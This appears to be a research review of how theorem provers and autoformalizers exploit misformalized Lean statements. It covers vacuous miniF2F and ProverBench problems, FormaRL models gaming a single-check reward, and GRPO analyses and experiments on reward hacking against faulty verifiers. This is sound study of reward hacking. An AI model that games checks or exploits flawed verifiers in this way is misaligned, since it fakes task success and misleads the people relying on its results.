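The conjecturer trains on those of its earlier conjectures that the prover could only just prove. If $\hat p$ is the share of the prover's attempts that succeed, and $\tau$ is some low cutoff, the condition is

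$$0 < \hat p \le \tau.$$

The lower bound removes false statements and true ones that are still too hard for the prover. The upper bound removes `True` and anything else the prover can easily prove. *STP* also requires conjectures to pass "elegancy filters".

As in AlphaProof's training, a vacuous statement can get through if the contradiction in its hypotheses is hard to spot. An invented example is the conjecture that if x, y and z are integers with x² + y² = 4z + 3, then xyz is divisible by 7. No such integers exist, because a sum of two squares never leaves remainder 3 when divided by 4. If the prover derives this contradiction in one attempt out of twenty, the conjecture has a success rate of 5% and looks like a good, challenging exercise. The conjecturer may then learn to write more like it. A filter for elegance might not remove the statement, since it is short and tidy.

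*A Theoretical Framework for Self-Play Theorem Proving Algorithms* (2026) describes the roles of prover and conjecturer as cooperative, unlike those of opponents in self-play chess, who can punish each other's bad habits. When the prover barely proves a degenerate conjecture, both roles get a training example and neither is penalized.

The known problems with STP are milder than this. According to *LeanConjecturer* (2025), STP's conjectures tend to concentrate on particular topics even when the starting statements are varied, and its training can be unstable. Dong and Ma's results suggest that many of the conjectures were good exercises. STP proved 28.5% of the statements in Lean Workbook, compared with 13.1% for the best earlier result from expert iteration. A habit of looking for contradictions could account for some of that, since Lean Workbook has faulty statements too. But STP also solved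 65.0% of the miniF2F test problems and 8 of 644 PutnamBench problems, with 3,200 attempts at each, and the conjecturer wrote none of these benchmarks.

### Autoformalizers

An autoformalizer writes a statement without a proof, so its reward can't come from checking a proof. In *FormaRL*, Huang, Jin and colleagues (2025) gave a translation a reward of 1 if Lean compiled it and a language model, usually DeepSeek-V3, judged it consistent with the English problem, and 0 otherwise. This method needs no reference translations, and they trained on only 859 problems from miniF2F and ProofNet.

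They also tried each half of the reward alone, and the model quickly learned to game it. When compiling was enough, the model gave the same simple, irrelevant statement whatever the problem was. For an exercise in complex analysis it wrote

```
theorem realPartConstantImpliesConstant : False := sorry
```

This compiles because of the `sorry`. On ProofNet, all of this model's outputs compiled, but the judge accepted none of them. When the judge's approval alone was enough to earn the reward, the model copied English sentences from the problem into its answer. The judge accepted 74.66% of these outputs, but only 0.27% compiled, and none passed both checks.

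With both halves in place, the share of ProofNet translations that passed rose from 4.04% to 26.15%. A language model also judged the translations in this evaluation, so the increase could partly reflect translations that fool judges. Huang and colleagues therefore reviewed by hand 100 translations from their own model and 100 from RAutoformalizer, an earlier system. For their model, the human reviewers accepted 38.8% and the judge, Qwen2.5-7B, accepted 50.4%. For RAutoformalizer, the figures were 25.0% and 37.4%.

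The judge's pass rate was about 12 points too high in both cases, so the training did not seem to have produced translations that fooled the judge more often. Huang and colleagues conclude that there is no evidence of reward hacking, and report that tests with other judges support this. That seems fair, although samples of 100 would not reveal a small effect. The same figures imply that at least 23% of the translations the judge accepted from their model were wrong, and a prover would then get those statements as exercises.

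One translation from the model trained with both checks is particularly bad. The problem is to show that if f is holomorphic (differentiable as a complex function) on an open set and its imaginary part is constant, then f is constant. In the Lean version, the hypothesis about f includes the claim that *every* set of complex numbers is open. This is false, since a set with a single point is not open, so the statement is vacuously true. The other hypothesis should require the imaginary part to be constant, but it requires only that f(z) and f(w) have equal imaginary parts when f(z) = f(w), which holds for any function. Huang and colleagues do not say whether the judge accepted this translation.

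### Comparing the guards

Comparing a specification with a reference can be very reliable, because a proof settles it. But somebody has to supply the reference, and a weak reference lets weak specifications through. New conjectures like STP's have no reference. Huang and colleagues suggest adding a logical equivalence test to their reward, but that would require the reference translations that their method avoids.

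Penalties for triviality require neither a reference nor an informal original, but their effectiveness depends heavily on how good the tester is. STP's upper bound removes only statements the current prover can prove easily, and AlphaVerus's exploit model finds only loopholes it can use itself. AlphaVerus feeds successful exploits back to that model as examples, which should help it keep up as the translator improves. However, no test for triviality can detect a statement that is wrong but difficult to prove.

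A second model can compare a statement with the informal problem, so it can in principle notice a difficult but wrong statement without a reference. Its problem is that it makes mistakes, and a model in training gets many chances to find them. Huang and colleagues tested their judges on wrong translations that a language model had made by altering correct ones. On ProofNet, DeepSeek-V3 rejected 93.5% of them and Qwen2.5-7B rejected 79.7%. If Qwen sees eight wrong translations of the same problem, and its errors are independent, the chance that it rejects them all is

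$$0.797^8 \approx 16\%.$$

For DeepSeek-V3 the same calculation gives about 59%. Huang and colleagues saw this danger and did not use the judge to pick the best of several translations in their evaluations. But their training method also samples several translations of each problem and reinforces the ones the judge accepts. If some kinds of mistake get past the judge more often than others, training will favour those mistakes, and the judge's error rate on the altered statements will then underestimate its error rate during training.

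## Spring 2025: DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and the wrongly stated benchmark problems

AlphaVerus, *Re:Form* and FormaRL report exploits found in their own training runs, but it was outsiders who found one in the finished DeepSeek-Prover-V2. DeepSeek released the prover on 30 April 2025 with a record score on miniF2F, and by the next day users of the Lean forum had noticed that one of its proofs worked only because the formal statement was vacuous. They also found many mistakes in ProverBench, a benchmark DeepSeek had released with the model.

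### Training and first results

Ren, Shao and colleagues (2025) describe two models in *DeepSeek-Prover-V2*, one with 671 billion parameters and one with 7 billion. They began with expert iteration on machine-translated statements and several public collections, including Lean Workbook and the data behind STP and Goedel-Prover. They also used the 244 validation problems from miniF2F and kept its 244 test problems for evaluation only.

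Next, Ren and colleagues collected a few hundred worked examples. DeepSeek-V3, a general-purpose model, reasoned about a theorem in English and split it into lemmas, and a 7-billion-parameter prover proved the lemmas one at a time. After fine-tuning the large model on all this material, they started the reinforcement learning. Each iteration took 256 statements and sampled 32 proofs of each. The reward was the usual 1 or 0. Early in the run, they also penalized proofs that left out the lemmas the model had planned.

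Ren and colleagues chose statements that were hard for the fine-tuned model but that it could already prove. Like the selection rules of AlphaProof and STP, this rule can let through vacuous statements whose contradiction is hard to find. They say that the expert iteration largely followed the earlier DeepSeek-Prover papers, so they may have used hypothesis rejection again, but they do not mention it.

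These are the results they first published for the large model:

| Benchmark | Attempts per problem | Solved |
|---|---|---|
| miniF2F, test half | 1 | 61.9% |
| miniF2F, test half | 32 | 82.4% |
| miniF2F, test half | 8,192 | 88.9% (217 of 244) |
| ProofNet, test half | 1,024 | 37.1% |
| PutnamBench | 1,024 | 49 of 658 |
| ProverBench | 512 | 59.1% |

The best earlier miniF2F score in their comparison was 80.7%, also with 8,192 attempts, from Kimina-Prover Preview, a 72-billion-parameter model released two weeks before. InfoQ's *DeepSeek Launches Prover-V2 Open-Source LLM for Formal Math Proofs* (2025) reported the new results and a warning from Elliot Glazer, lead mathematician at the research organisation Epoch AI, about "potentially misformalized examples". Glazer also suspected that some of the PutnamBench proofs were not valid proofs, and these turned out to involve a bug in Lean's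 front end.

### mathd_algebra_275

The vacuous statement is a school algebra problem from the test half of miniF2F. If

$$\left(\sqrt[4]{11}\right)^{3x-3} = \frac{1}{5},$$

what is the same root raised to the power 6x + 2? Write a for the fourth root of 11. Squaring both sides gives a^(6x−6) = 1/25, and multiplying by a⁸, which is 11² = 121, gives a^(6x+2) = 121/25. The Lean version that DeepSeek and the Kimina team both used was

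```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ (1 / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

The 11 is a real number here, but the exponent 1/4 is not declared as one, so Lean treats it as a division of natural numbers, which rounds down to 0. Since 11⁰ = 1, and 1 to any power is 1, the hypothesis `h` reduces to 1 = 1/5 and the conclusion to 1 = 121/25. Ying and colleagues had found the same mistake in Lean Workbook, with an exponent of 1/3.

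Thomas Zhu described the problem in Rute's forum thread on ProverBench and proved it with a single tactic, `norm_num at h`. The tactic evaluates the numbers in the hypothesis `h` and reduces `h` to false, which completes the proof. DeepSeek-Prover-V2's proof used `exfalso`, as did the proof of `square_of_x`. Kimina-Prover had not solved the problem.

The intended solution fails on this statement at the step a⁸ = 121, because a⁸ is 1 in Lean's version. Since the conclusion is false, any proof that Lean accepts must use the false hypothesis. A prover can therefore get credit here only through an exploit, and Kimina-Prover may have failed because it kept attempting the algebra.

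To correct the statement, it is enough to make the exponent a real number:

```
theorem mathd_algebra_275 (x : ℝ)
    (h : ((11 : ℝ) ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 4)) ^ (3 * x - 3) = 1 / 5) :
    ((11 : ℝ) ^ ((1 : ℝ) / 4)) ^ (6 * x + 2) = 121 / 25
```

Harmonic, a company that builds provers, had already fixed the problem in its own edition of miniF2F, but few others used that edition. The Kimina team accepted a correction from Zhu about four hours after Zhu first mentioned the problem.

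DeepSeek-Prover-V2 would probably have solved the corrected version as well. Ren and colleagues report that it solved all 70 test problems in the same category, algebra from a collection called MATH, and most of those are presumably stated correctly. So the exploit probably had little effect on the score. It is more interesting as evidence of what the model does when a problem contains a contradiction.

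Hypothesis rejection, a check from DeepSeek's own 2024 paper, would have caught this error, because Zhu's single tactic is enough to prove `False` from `h`. In mid-April, Baksys (2025) had opened a forum discussion of the model *Kimina Prover Preview*, where Rute warned that miniF2F contained many wrong problems and suggested running a prover on the negation of each. That method would have missed this error, because it would expose false statements but not vacuous ones.

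### The statements that DeepSeek did repair

Ren and colleagues at DeepSeek started from the Kimina team's revised miniF2F and corrected three more statements, two in the validation half and one in the test half. An appendix to their paper shows each statement before and after correction.

In one of these, `mathd_algebra_247`, t = 2s − s² and s = n² − 2ⁿ + 1, and the task is to find t when n = 3. The answer is 0. The Lean version introduced n twice, once before the formula for s and again just before the condition n = 3. This created two separate variables, so the condition did not apply to the n in the formula. If that n is 2, then s = 1 and t = 1 rather than 0, so the statement was false.

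Another, `induction_sum_odd`, should say that the first n odd numbers add up to n². A misplaced bracket left the "+ 1" outside the sum:

$$\left(\sum_{k=0}^{n-1} 2k\right) + 1 = n^2.$$

The left side is n² − n + 1, which equals n² only for n = 1, so this statement was false too.

The last one concerns the inequality

$$\prod_{k=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{1}{k^3}\right) \le 3 - \frac{1}{n}.$$

Here the Lean version had no brackets around 1 + 1/k³. The product therefore covers only the 1, and the k in 1/k³ is an undeclared name, which Lean turns into a new parameter. This k is most likely a real number, like the 1 it divides. In that case the statement is false, because n = 1 and k = 1/2 make the left side 9 and the right side 2. If Lean made k a natural number, the statement would be true and very easy to prove, because the left side is at most 2 and the right side is at least 2.

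So at least two of the three repaired errors, and almost certainly all of them, made the problem impossible. The error in `mathd_algebra_275`, which made the problem easy, was not fixed. Three repairs are too few to prove a pattern, but there is a good reason to expect one. A team that wants a higher score will read the statement of a school exercise that its prover has failed to solve in thousands of attempts, but it doesn't have the same reason to read the statement of a problem that the prover has solved.

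In a similar case on the forum, Deming Xu could not get DeepSeek's model to prove the miniF2F problem `amc12b_2021_p3`, which asks for the solution of an equation with nested fractions. Xu found that Lean's rule for division by zero made the proof more awkward than the one on paper, because it has to deal with zero denominators that the original problem excludes. The formal statement was true but harder than the original, and it got attention because the model had failed to prove it.

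Repairs of this kind are correct, but they can only raise a score. One of DeepSeek's three repairs was to a problem in the test half. Whichever problem it was, the model solved it, because Ren and colleagues report perfect test scores in both categories the three problems come from. The repair therefore added one solved problem out of 244, or 0.4 percentage points, the same as `mathd_algebra_275`.

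Errors that help the prover are found when someone reads its successful proofs. George Tsoukalas, who maintains PutnamBench, read the large model's solutions to 49 problems. In early June, he reported in Jiang's thread on the model that all the proofs passed a strict checker, but that small mistakes in two of the formal statements made them much easier than the original problems. After DeepSeek received the corrected statements, its total fell to 47, so the model apparently could not prove either one. Tsoukalas still considered the result a large step forward. The review took about a month, and such checks are correspondingly rare.

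In *DeepSeek-Prover V2 TODO List*, Rute (2025) guessed that the common version of miniF2F contained more false statements than vacuous ones. If so, correcting both kinds might have raised DeepSeek's score.

### ProverBench

Of ProverBench's 325 problems, 15 come from recent rounds of the AIME, an American school competition, and 310 come from textbooks and tutorials. Ren and colleagues do not describe any check of the formal statements. Within a day of the release, Alex Meiburg reported in Rute's thread that roughly a third of the problems contained the keyword `axiom`, which makes Lean accept a claim without proof.

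One of them describes a linear map T that takes pairs of integers to integers, with T(1, 0) = 3 and T(0, 1) = −5. The task is to show that T(x, y) = 3x − 5y. The Lean version gives the two conditions like this (comments added):

```
variable (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)

axiom T10 : T (1, 0) = 3     -- first condition
axiom T01 : T (0, 1) = -5    -- second condition
```

The lemma to be proved, `T_expression`, then states the formula for all integers x and y. The symbol `→+` stands for a map that respects addition. Lean's `variable` command adds an arbitrary T to each later declaration that mentions T, so under `T10`, *every* such map sends (1, 0) to 3. The translation looks good only if one reads `variable` as fixing a single T. The map that sends everything to 0 is a counterexample, so the axiom implies that 0 = 3. Eric Wieser derived `False` from it with one tactic, `cases T10 0`, in which the last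 0 is the zero map, and any statement, including the lemma, can be proved from `False`.

A correct version makes the two conditions hypotheses of the lemma, so that they apply only to the T in question:

```
lemma T_expression (T : ℤ × ℤ →+ ℤ)
    (h10 : T (1, 0) = 3) (h01 : T (0, 1) = -5) :
    ∀ (x y : ℤ), T (x, y) = 3 * x - 5 * y
```

The year before, Graph2Tac had exploited a stray axiom in the tlc package, where the theorems themselves were sound. Here the problem's own conditions are mistakenly written as axioms. Listing the axioms a proof depends on would reveal `T10`, but a checker that permits every axiom in the problem file would still accept the proof.

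Not all of the axioms were contradictory. Zhu noticed that some came from exercises with several parts, where the result of part (a) had been made an axiom for part (b). This is harmless if part (a) is true and correctly stated, though making it a hypothesis would have been safer.

Other problems were false. Niels Voss checked three consecutive number theory problems and found all three false as written. One is the claim that for every real α there are infinitely many pairs of *positive* integers p and q with |α − p/q| < 1/q². For α = −2 there are none, since the left side is always greater than 2. This mistake is already in the English version. Another problem is meant to state that 4kxy − 1 never divides xᵐ + yⁿ. The Lean version names the sum z inside a hypothesis and then uses z in the conclusion, where the name no longer refers to anything, so Lean makes it a new parameter without warning.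 With all five original variables equal to 1, 4kxy − 1 is 3, which divides the new z when z is also 3. The third problem does not account for the prime 2.

A mistake can also be harmless. One problem asks for the derivative of eˣ at x = e, but the formal version doesn't define `e`, so it stands for an arbitrary real number. The statement is still true because eˣ is its own derivative everywhere.

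The 59.1% in DeepSeek's table is hard to interpret because some of these defects help a prover and others stop it. Rute recommended that DeepSeek go through the whole benchmark, not just fix the problems named on the forum. Rute suggested checking separately whether each problem is true in English and in Lean, with particular attention to subtraction of natural numbers, division by zero and the case n = 0.

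### DeepSeek's response

DeepSeek said little in public. Huajian Xin, lead author on the earlier DeepSeek-Prover papers, had since left the company. On 2 May Xin wrote in Jiang's thread that the current team was on holiday, and promised to ask them about the checking software. Two weeks later Xin explained that the company "rarely discusses things directly with the public" and that the team was working with the maintainers of the benchmarks. Nobody from the current team explained the proof of `mathd_algebra_275` in that thread.

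The company revised its paper in the summer. According to Rute, who drew attention to the new version in August, the company acknowledged the front-end bug and gave an example of a statement exploit, in which the model had used inconsistent hypotheses in the CombiBench problem `imosl_2011_c6`. That problem, from the 2011 International Mathematical Olympiad shortlist, is about the smallest period of an infinite word. Its formal statement is evidently the one that Ammanamanchi and colleagues later found to be vacuous because zero counts as a period.

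### Learned in training or found by sampling?

In Rute's thread, Zhu suggested that reinforcement learning might have taught the model "to recognize and exploit some formalization errors". A user posting as GasStationManager made a stronger and more general claim in a comment on the front-end bug in Rute's other thread, saying that any model trained this way will use an exploit once it finds one, because it earns the same reward as a correct proof. Both suggestions are plausible, but a single proof is not much evidence for them.

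If DeepSeek kept the test half out of training, as it reports, the model had not practised on `mathd_algebra_275`. If training taught it the exploit, it must then have learned something more general from other statements, such as a habit of testing hypotheses for contradictions, or the fact that 1/4 in an exponent can mean 0. The training data gave it opportunities to learn both, and included Lean Workbook, where the same exponent mistake had turned up. It is not known how many such statements remained in the set DeepSeek used, or how often the model earned a reward for proving one.

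Luck is a simpler explanation. With 8,192 attempts, a model has an even chance of solving a problem even if each attempt has only about a 1 in 12,000 chance of success. A model that hardly ever tries `exfalso` on a school algebra problem could still try it once in that many attempts.

The comparison with Kimina-Prover does not rule this out. Its best score also came from 8,192 attempts. Suppose that both models had the same probability *s* of solving the problem within that budget. The chance that DeepSeek's model would succeed and Kimina-Prover fail is then

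$$s(1 - s) \le \tfrac{1}{4}.$$

So chance alone would produce the observed pattern up to a quarter of the time. Knowing how many of DeepSeek's 8,192 attempts found the contradiction would be much more informative, but Ren and colleagues do not report such counts.

The CombiBench case is harder to explain by luck. In the first version of the paper, Ren and colleagues allowed only 16 attempts per problem on that benchmark. If the exploit of `imosl_2011_c6` came from that evaluation, a model with a success rate of one in 12,000 per attempt would have had little more than a 0.1% chance of finding it. For an even chance, it would have needed a success rate of about 4% per attempt. This suggests that the model found contradictions fairly regularly, at least on some statements.

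That still leaves open where the ability came from, because finding contradictions is also a normal part of proving theorems. Ren and colleagues print the model's proof of a problem from the 1992 International Mathematical Olympiad, in which an unknown k can only be 1, 2 or 3. No solution exists for k = 1, so the model rules out that case with `exfalso`, followed by `norm_num` applied to the hypotheses. Proving `mathd_algebra_275` requires the same tools. Their use in the olympiad problem is sound, so a prover trained only on faithful statements would need them too.

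A prover could sometimes find the contradiction by accident. `norm_num at h` is a common way to simplify a hypothesis before starting on the algebra, and here it would finish the proof at once. DeepSeek's proof was probably not accidental in this way. The model writes a whole proof before Lean checks any of it, so it wrote `exfalso` without seeing how Lean would simplify the hypothesis.

Comparing the model before and after reinforcement learning would help separate these explanations, but the paper contains no such comparison. In Jiang's thread, Ayush Agrawal asked how much reinforcement learning had added to the fine-tuned model even on ordinary problems. Xin did not know, and nobody else there had inside knowledge. The paper does compare proofs written with and without step-by-step reasoning in English. With 8,192 attempts, the model scores 88.9% on miniF2F with the reasoning and 78.3%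 without it. But these are two ways of prompting the same model, so the difference is weak evidence of what reinforcement learning did.

The right experiment would use a set of vacuous statements that the model had never seen, along with a corrected version of each. If the exploit was luck, the share of attempts that find the contradiction should be tiny both before and after training, and a second run of 8,192 attempts might well fail to prove `mathd_algebra_275`. If training taught the model to exploit bad statements, the share should rise clearly during training, and the model might also start looking for contradictions in the corrected versions, which contain none. If the exploit came from ordinary skill, the share should rise roughly in step with the model's success on sound problems that need a proof by contradiction.

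The last two possibilities would be hard to tell apart without a second model, trained the same way but with the vacuous statements removed from its training data. The experiment should also test the model before any fine-tuning, because expert iteration, like reinforcement learning, rewards accepted proofs and could have taught the habit first.

Ordinary skill is enough to explain `mathd_algebra_275` on the evidence so far, and luck could have played a part. The CombiBench case makes it unlikely that luck alone explains the model's behaviour in general. Zhu's suggestion is still a reasonable guess, but nobody has tested it on this model.

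Other provers offer little further evidence. *ProofGate* (Yang, Satarla and Marripalapu) audited 438 released miniF2F proofs from DeepSeek-Prover-V2 and 197 from Kimina-Prover. All of DeepSeek's passed a strict check of the kernel and axioms, which is expected because a proof from a false hypothesis is still valid. *ProofGate* also compared the meaning of the formal and informal statements using a text-similarity model, which flagged 15.2% of DeepSeek's test items as mismatched. That method is too crude to show which mismatches made a proof easier.

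*Goedel-Prover-V2* reports that a model with only 8 billion parameters solved 84.6% of miniF2F with 32 attempts per problem, ahead of DeepSeek's 82.4%. That is a lead of about five problems on a test set of 244. But Yang and colleagues found that the files released as the model's miniF2F proofs contained only the benchmark statements, with `sorry` in place of each proof, so outsiders cannot use them to see how the model handled the vacuous statements.

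## How reward for accepted proofs strengthens an exploit

Nobody has measured how much reinforcement learning contributed to DeepSeek-Prover-V2's exploits, but the update rule shows how it could. The size of the effect depends on how often an exploit succeeds, which statements are in the training set, and whether a trick learned on one wrongly formalized statement works on others.

### The group-relative update

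He and colleagues' prover and DeepSeek-Prover-V1.5 both learned by Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a widely used policy-gradient method. For a statement $x$, the current model $\pi_{\text{old}}$ writes $G$ proofs $y_1, \dots, y_G$, and Lean's verdicts give them rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$ of 1 or 0. Write $\mu$ for the mean of these rewards and $\sigma$ for their standard deviation. The advantage of a proof is its reward relative to the rest of the group:

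$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma}.$$

Training then changes the model $\pi$ so as to increase

$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G} \min\bigl(\rho_i A_i,\ \text{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\,A_i\bigr), \qquad \rho_i = \frac{\pi(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)},$$

usually minus a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. A positive advantage pushes the probability of a proof up, and a negative one pushes it down. The clipping removes the incentive to raise a proof's probability by more than a factor of $1 + \epsilon$ in one update.

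Suppose the model writes 32 proofs of `square_of_x`, the mistranslated exercise about 2 − x = 5, and only two succeed, both by deriving the contradiction. The mean reward is 2/32 = 0.0625 and the standard deviation is about 0.242, so

$$A_{\text{exploit}} = \frac{1 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx +3.87, \qquad A_{\text{failure}} = \frac{0 - 0.0625}{0.242} \approx -0.26.$$

If a share $p$ of the proofs of a statement succeed, each success gets $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$ and each failure gets $-\sqrt{p/(1-p)}$. The update therefore reinforces each successful proof more strongly when fewer proofs of that statement succeed.

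If all 32 proofs succeed or all 32 fail, every reward equals the mean and the signal is zero. Otherwise, the positive advantages of $k$ successes in a group of $G$ proofs add up to $\sqrt{k(G-k)}$. For a group of 32, that is 7.7 for two successes, 16 for sixteen and 5.6 for thirty-one. A vacuous statement therefore has the most influence when the model exploits it about half the time, and none once the model exploits it every time. By then the model has learned the exploit, and the reward from that statement will not make the model unlearn it.

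### Rare proofs and rank bias

He and colleagues found that GRPO seldom reinforces rare proofs, although the figure of +3.87 suggests that it is very good at picking up rare tricks. For the first 800 training problems, they ranked the 32 proofs in each group by probability under the initial model and checked whether training had made the accepted ones more likely. It usually had for proofs that were already probable, but almost never for the least probable ones. They call this rank bias and attribute it to the optimizer, since the objective itself does not favour probable proofs. The trained model did better than the original with up to 16 attempts per problem, but worse with very many attempts.

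Rank bias may not protect a prover from every rare exploit, because it depends on how improbable the text of a particular proof is, whereas the advantage depends on how rarely any proof of the statement succeeds. The probability of a text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so short texts tend to be more probable. The two-line proof of `square_of_x` could easily rank near the top of a group of long, failed attempts at algebra. Rank bias should therefore hold back long and unusual exploits more than short ones. This applies less to provers that reason at length in English before the proof, because the reasoning is part of the text too.

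To counter rank bias, He et al. reduced the reward for accepted proofs by up to about a quarter, with the largest reduction for the most probable proofs, and took two optimization steps per batch instead of one. During training, their model solved 8,065 of 9,600 problems, compared with 7,860 for ordinary GRPO and 7,707 for the untrained model. These changes improved search, but they would also strengthen rare exploits, because they boost any rare proof that Lean accepts.

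These models saw each training statement only once, so their improvement during training must have come from habits that transferred between statements. With exploits, too, the habit of testing hypotheses for contradictions is more worrying than the memory of one wrongly formalized statement.

### What a solvability filter keeps

Groups in which every proof fails contribute nothing, so it makes sense to remove hopeless statements before training. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025), which trains a prover to correct its proofs using Lean's feedback, reports a typical filter that kept only statements the starting model proved in 1/8 to 1/2 of its attempts. That left about 3,800 statements for one 7-billion-parameter model and 1,700 for another.

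Such a filter changes the mix of errors. Let $s_t$ be the share of statements of type $t$ in the pool, and $K_t$ the fraction of that type that passes the filter. The share after filtering is

$$s_t' = \frac{s_t K_t}{\sum_u s_u K_u}.$$

A type of statement becomes more common if it passes more often than average. False statements have $K = 0$ and disappear. Vacuous and weakened statements are often easier to prove than faithful ones, so their share usually grows.

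The table uses invented numbers for a pool of 10,000 machine-translated statements. It assumes the prover can solve 20% of the faithful statements, 60% of the weakened ones and 70% of the vacuous ones. The last column adds a rule like Leanabell's.

| Kind of statement | Pool | Solved at least once | Solved in 1/8 to 1/2 of attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 7,000 | 1,400 | 500 |
| Weakened | 700 | 420 | 100 |
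| Vacuous | 300 | 210 | 60 |
| False | 2,000 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 10,000 | 2,030 | 660 |
| Weakened or vacuous | 10% | 31% | 24% |

The first filter keeps only solved statements, so it removes the two thirds of wrong statements that could never give the prover a reward. Every wrong statement that remains can give one. The error rate doesn't reflect this change, because 30% of the statements were wrong before filtering and 31% are wrong after it.

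The upper limit of 1/2 removes many of the trivial statements, so the share falls to 24% in the last column. That is still more than twice the original share, and the remaining statements are in the range where GRPO makes large updates. The result depends on these numbers. If most vacuous statements had obvious contradictions, for instance, the upper limit would remove nearly all of them.

GRPO also filters statements itself, because those that the model always or never solves give no signal. Filtering in advance mostly saves computation. Leaving the false statements in would not reduce the exploits' share of the update, because the false statements contribute nothing to it.

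### When accepted proofs rise and correct ones fall

More reward for exploits does not by itself mean less real mathematics, because a prover could improve at both. Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, work out when one comes at the expense of the other. (RLVR is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the general name for training on automatic checks.) They sort a model's outputs into correct ones, "hacks" that the verifier wrongly accepts, and rejected ones, with probabilities $p_G$, $p_H$ and $p_N$. Two quantities describe the state of training:

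$$p = p_G + p_H, \qquad q = \frac{p_H}{p_G + p_H}.$$

Here $p$ is the acceptance rate, which is also the average reward, and $q$ is the hacked share of accepted outputs. Since $p_G = p(1-q)$, the correct outputs change at the rate

$$\dot p_G = (1-q)\,\dot p - p\,\dot q.$$

The first term is the gain in correctness from rising acceptance, and the second is the loss as hacks become a larger share of accepted outputs. Reward rises while correctness falls when acceptance is rising but the loss exceeds the gain, so that $p\,\dot q > (1-q)\,\dot p$. For example, if acceptance rises from 50% to 60% while the hacked share of accepted outputs rises from 20% to 40%, correct outputs fall from 40% to 36% of all outputs.

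To find out when $q$ grows, Moya and colleagues look at how the three groups depend on the model's parameters. Let $\bar s_G$, $\bar s_H$ and $\bar s_N$ be the gradients of the log-probabilities of the groups. Each is the direction in which to move the parameters to make that group more likely. The hacked share grows, along with acceptance, exactly when

$$(\bar s_H - \bar s_G)^\top(\bar s_G - \bar s_N) + q\,\lVert \bar s_H - \bar s_G \rVert^2 > 0.$$

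The first term, "correctness-to-hack leakage", can be positive or negative. It is positive if the change that favours correct outputs over rejected ones also favours hacks over correct outputs. The second term, "hack bias", is never negative, and it increases with $q$ if the gradients stay the same. The more often the model already hacks, the more of the reward comes from hacks.

A toy model has only three possible outputs, one of each kind, and a softmax turns one adjustable score per output into probabilities. Its leakage term is −1 and its hack bias is $2q$, so the hacked share grows only if $q > 1/2$, and whichever kind of accepted output is already more common gains share. In a real model, all outputs share parameters, so the hacked share can start to grow from a smaller value. In one of Moya and colleagues' small simulations, the hacked share grew from a start of 0.3, and correctness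 first improved and then declined. From a start of 0.5, correctness declined throughout, and from 0.1, correctness and reward both improved.

They also trained a language model with half a billion parameters to replace digits according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and every prompt contained a hint with the right ending and a wrong beginning. They first trained the model on a mixture of correct, hacked and rejected answers, then ran 20 rounds of GRPO. On test prompts, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the answers, but only 2.2% were correct.

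The analysis assumes that the verifier never changes, that it accepts every correct output (no false negatives), and that the model follows the exact gradient. Lean fits the first assumption better than most verifiers do. The third is an idealization, because real training uses only a sample of proofs and cannot reinforce an exploit that never appears in the sample.

The model needs some adjustment to fit misformalized statements. Lean makes no error about the formal statement, so a proof should count as "correct" only if it also settles the informal problem. Under that definition, the assumption about false negatives fails. On `mathd_algebra_275`, the miniF2F problem with the fourth root of 11, Lean rejects the intended solution and accepts only exploits, so the intended solution earns no reward.

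A prover can use a statement exploit only on a wrong statement, which limits the damage compared with the digit task, where a hack was available on every prompt. In the invented pool above, exploits could account for at most 31% of the prover's successes if it solved everything that passed the first filter. Correct and exploiting proofs also mostly belong to different statements, so they compete only through the parameters they share. Learning to run `omega` on the hypotheses could well help with both. Nobody seems to have measured whether leakage is positive or negative in a real prover.

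### Experiments with faulty verifiers

If a verifier's mistakes were random, they would matter much less. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) models errors that strike independently of the output, and summarizes them as

$$J = 1 - \text{false positive rate} - \text{false negative rate}.$$

When $J$ is above 0, correct outputs still eventually dominate and the errors mainly slow training down, but wrong outputs dominate when $J$ is below 0. This result relies on errors averaging out, which doesn't happen with a vacuous statement because the same exploit is rewarded every time.

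*LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (Helff, Delfosse et al., 2026) tested a case close to a weakened statement. Its tasks describe trains labelled eastbound or westbound and ask for a logical rule that explains the labels, such as "a train is eastbound if it carries a red car". One verifier checked only that the answer gave every train the right label, so a model could pass by listing the eastbound trains by name instead of finding a rule. The other verifier renamed the trains and cars before checking, so a list of names failed but a real rule still worked.

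Helff and colleagues trained two copies of Olmo-3-7B for about 500 steps, one with each verifier. They scored both copies with both verifiers, with a maximum reward of 10. For the copy trained with the weak verifier, the two scores rose together until about step 250. After that, its score under the weak verifier kept rising while its score under the strict verifier levelled off, and by step 500 the gap was about 3.5 points. For the copy trained with the strict verifier, the gap stayed near zero. This is good evidence that the weak verifier caused the shortcuts, although there was only one training run with each verifier.

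They also tested finished models on 1,000 such tasks. GPT-5-mini took no shortcuts at its lowest reasoning effort, 32 at medium and more than 80 at the highest. Across all the models, 458 shortcuts came from the harder half of the tasks and only 40 from the easier half. A longer-trained version of Olmo's 32-billion-parameter model took 13 shortcuts, and the earlier version took none. So shortcuts appeared mostly where honest solutions were hard to find and the model had room to search for alternatives. A prover that gets thousands of attempts at an olympiad problem works under similar conditions.

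Unit tests that miss bugs resemble misformalized statements more closely in another respect, because each flaw is specific to one task. In *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, Zhang (2026) trained small coding models on 250 Python exercises. One group of runs used the original tests, about three per exercise, and the other used about a hundred generated tests. Each group had five runs of 400 steps, and everything else was the same.

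The original tests paid out 8.37 percentage points more reward. In 12% to 14% of the GRPO groups with any accepted program, depending on the model, *every* accepted program failed the stricter tests. All the positive advantage in those groups went to these programs, just as it goes to the exploits in the `square_of_x` example. (In the main model, about half of the programs that passed only the original tests were really wrong. Many of the others failed because of flaws in the stricter tests.)

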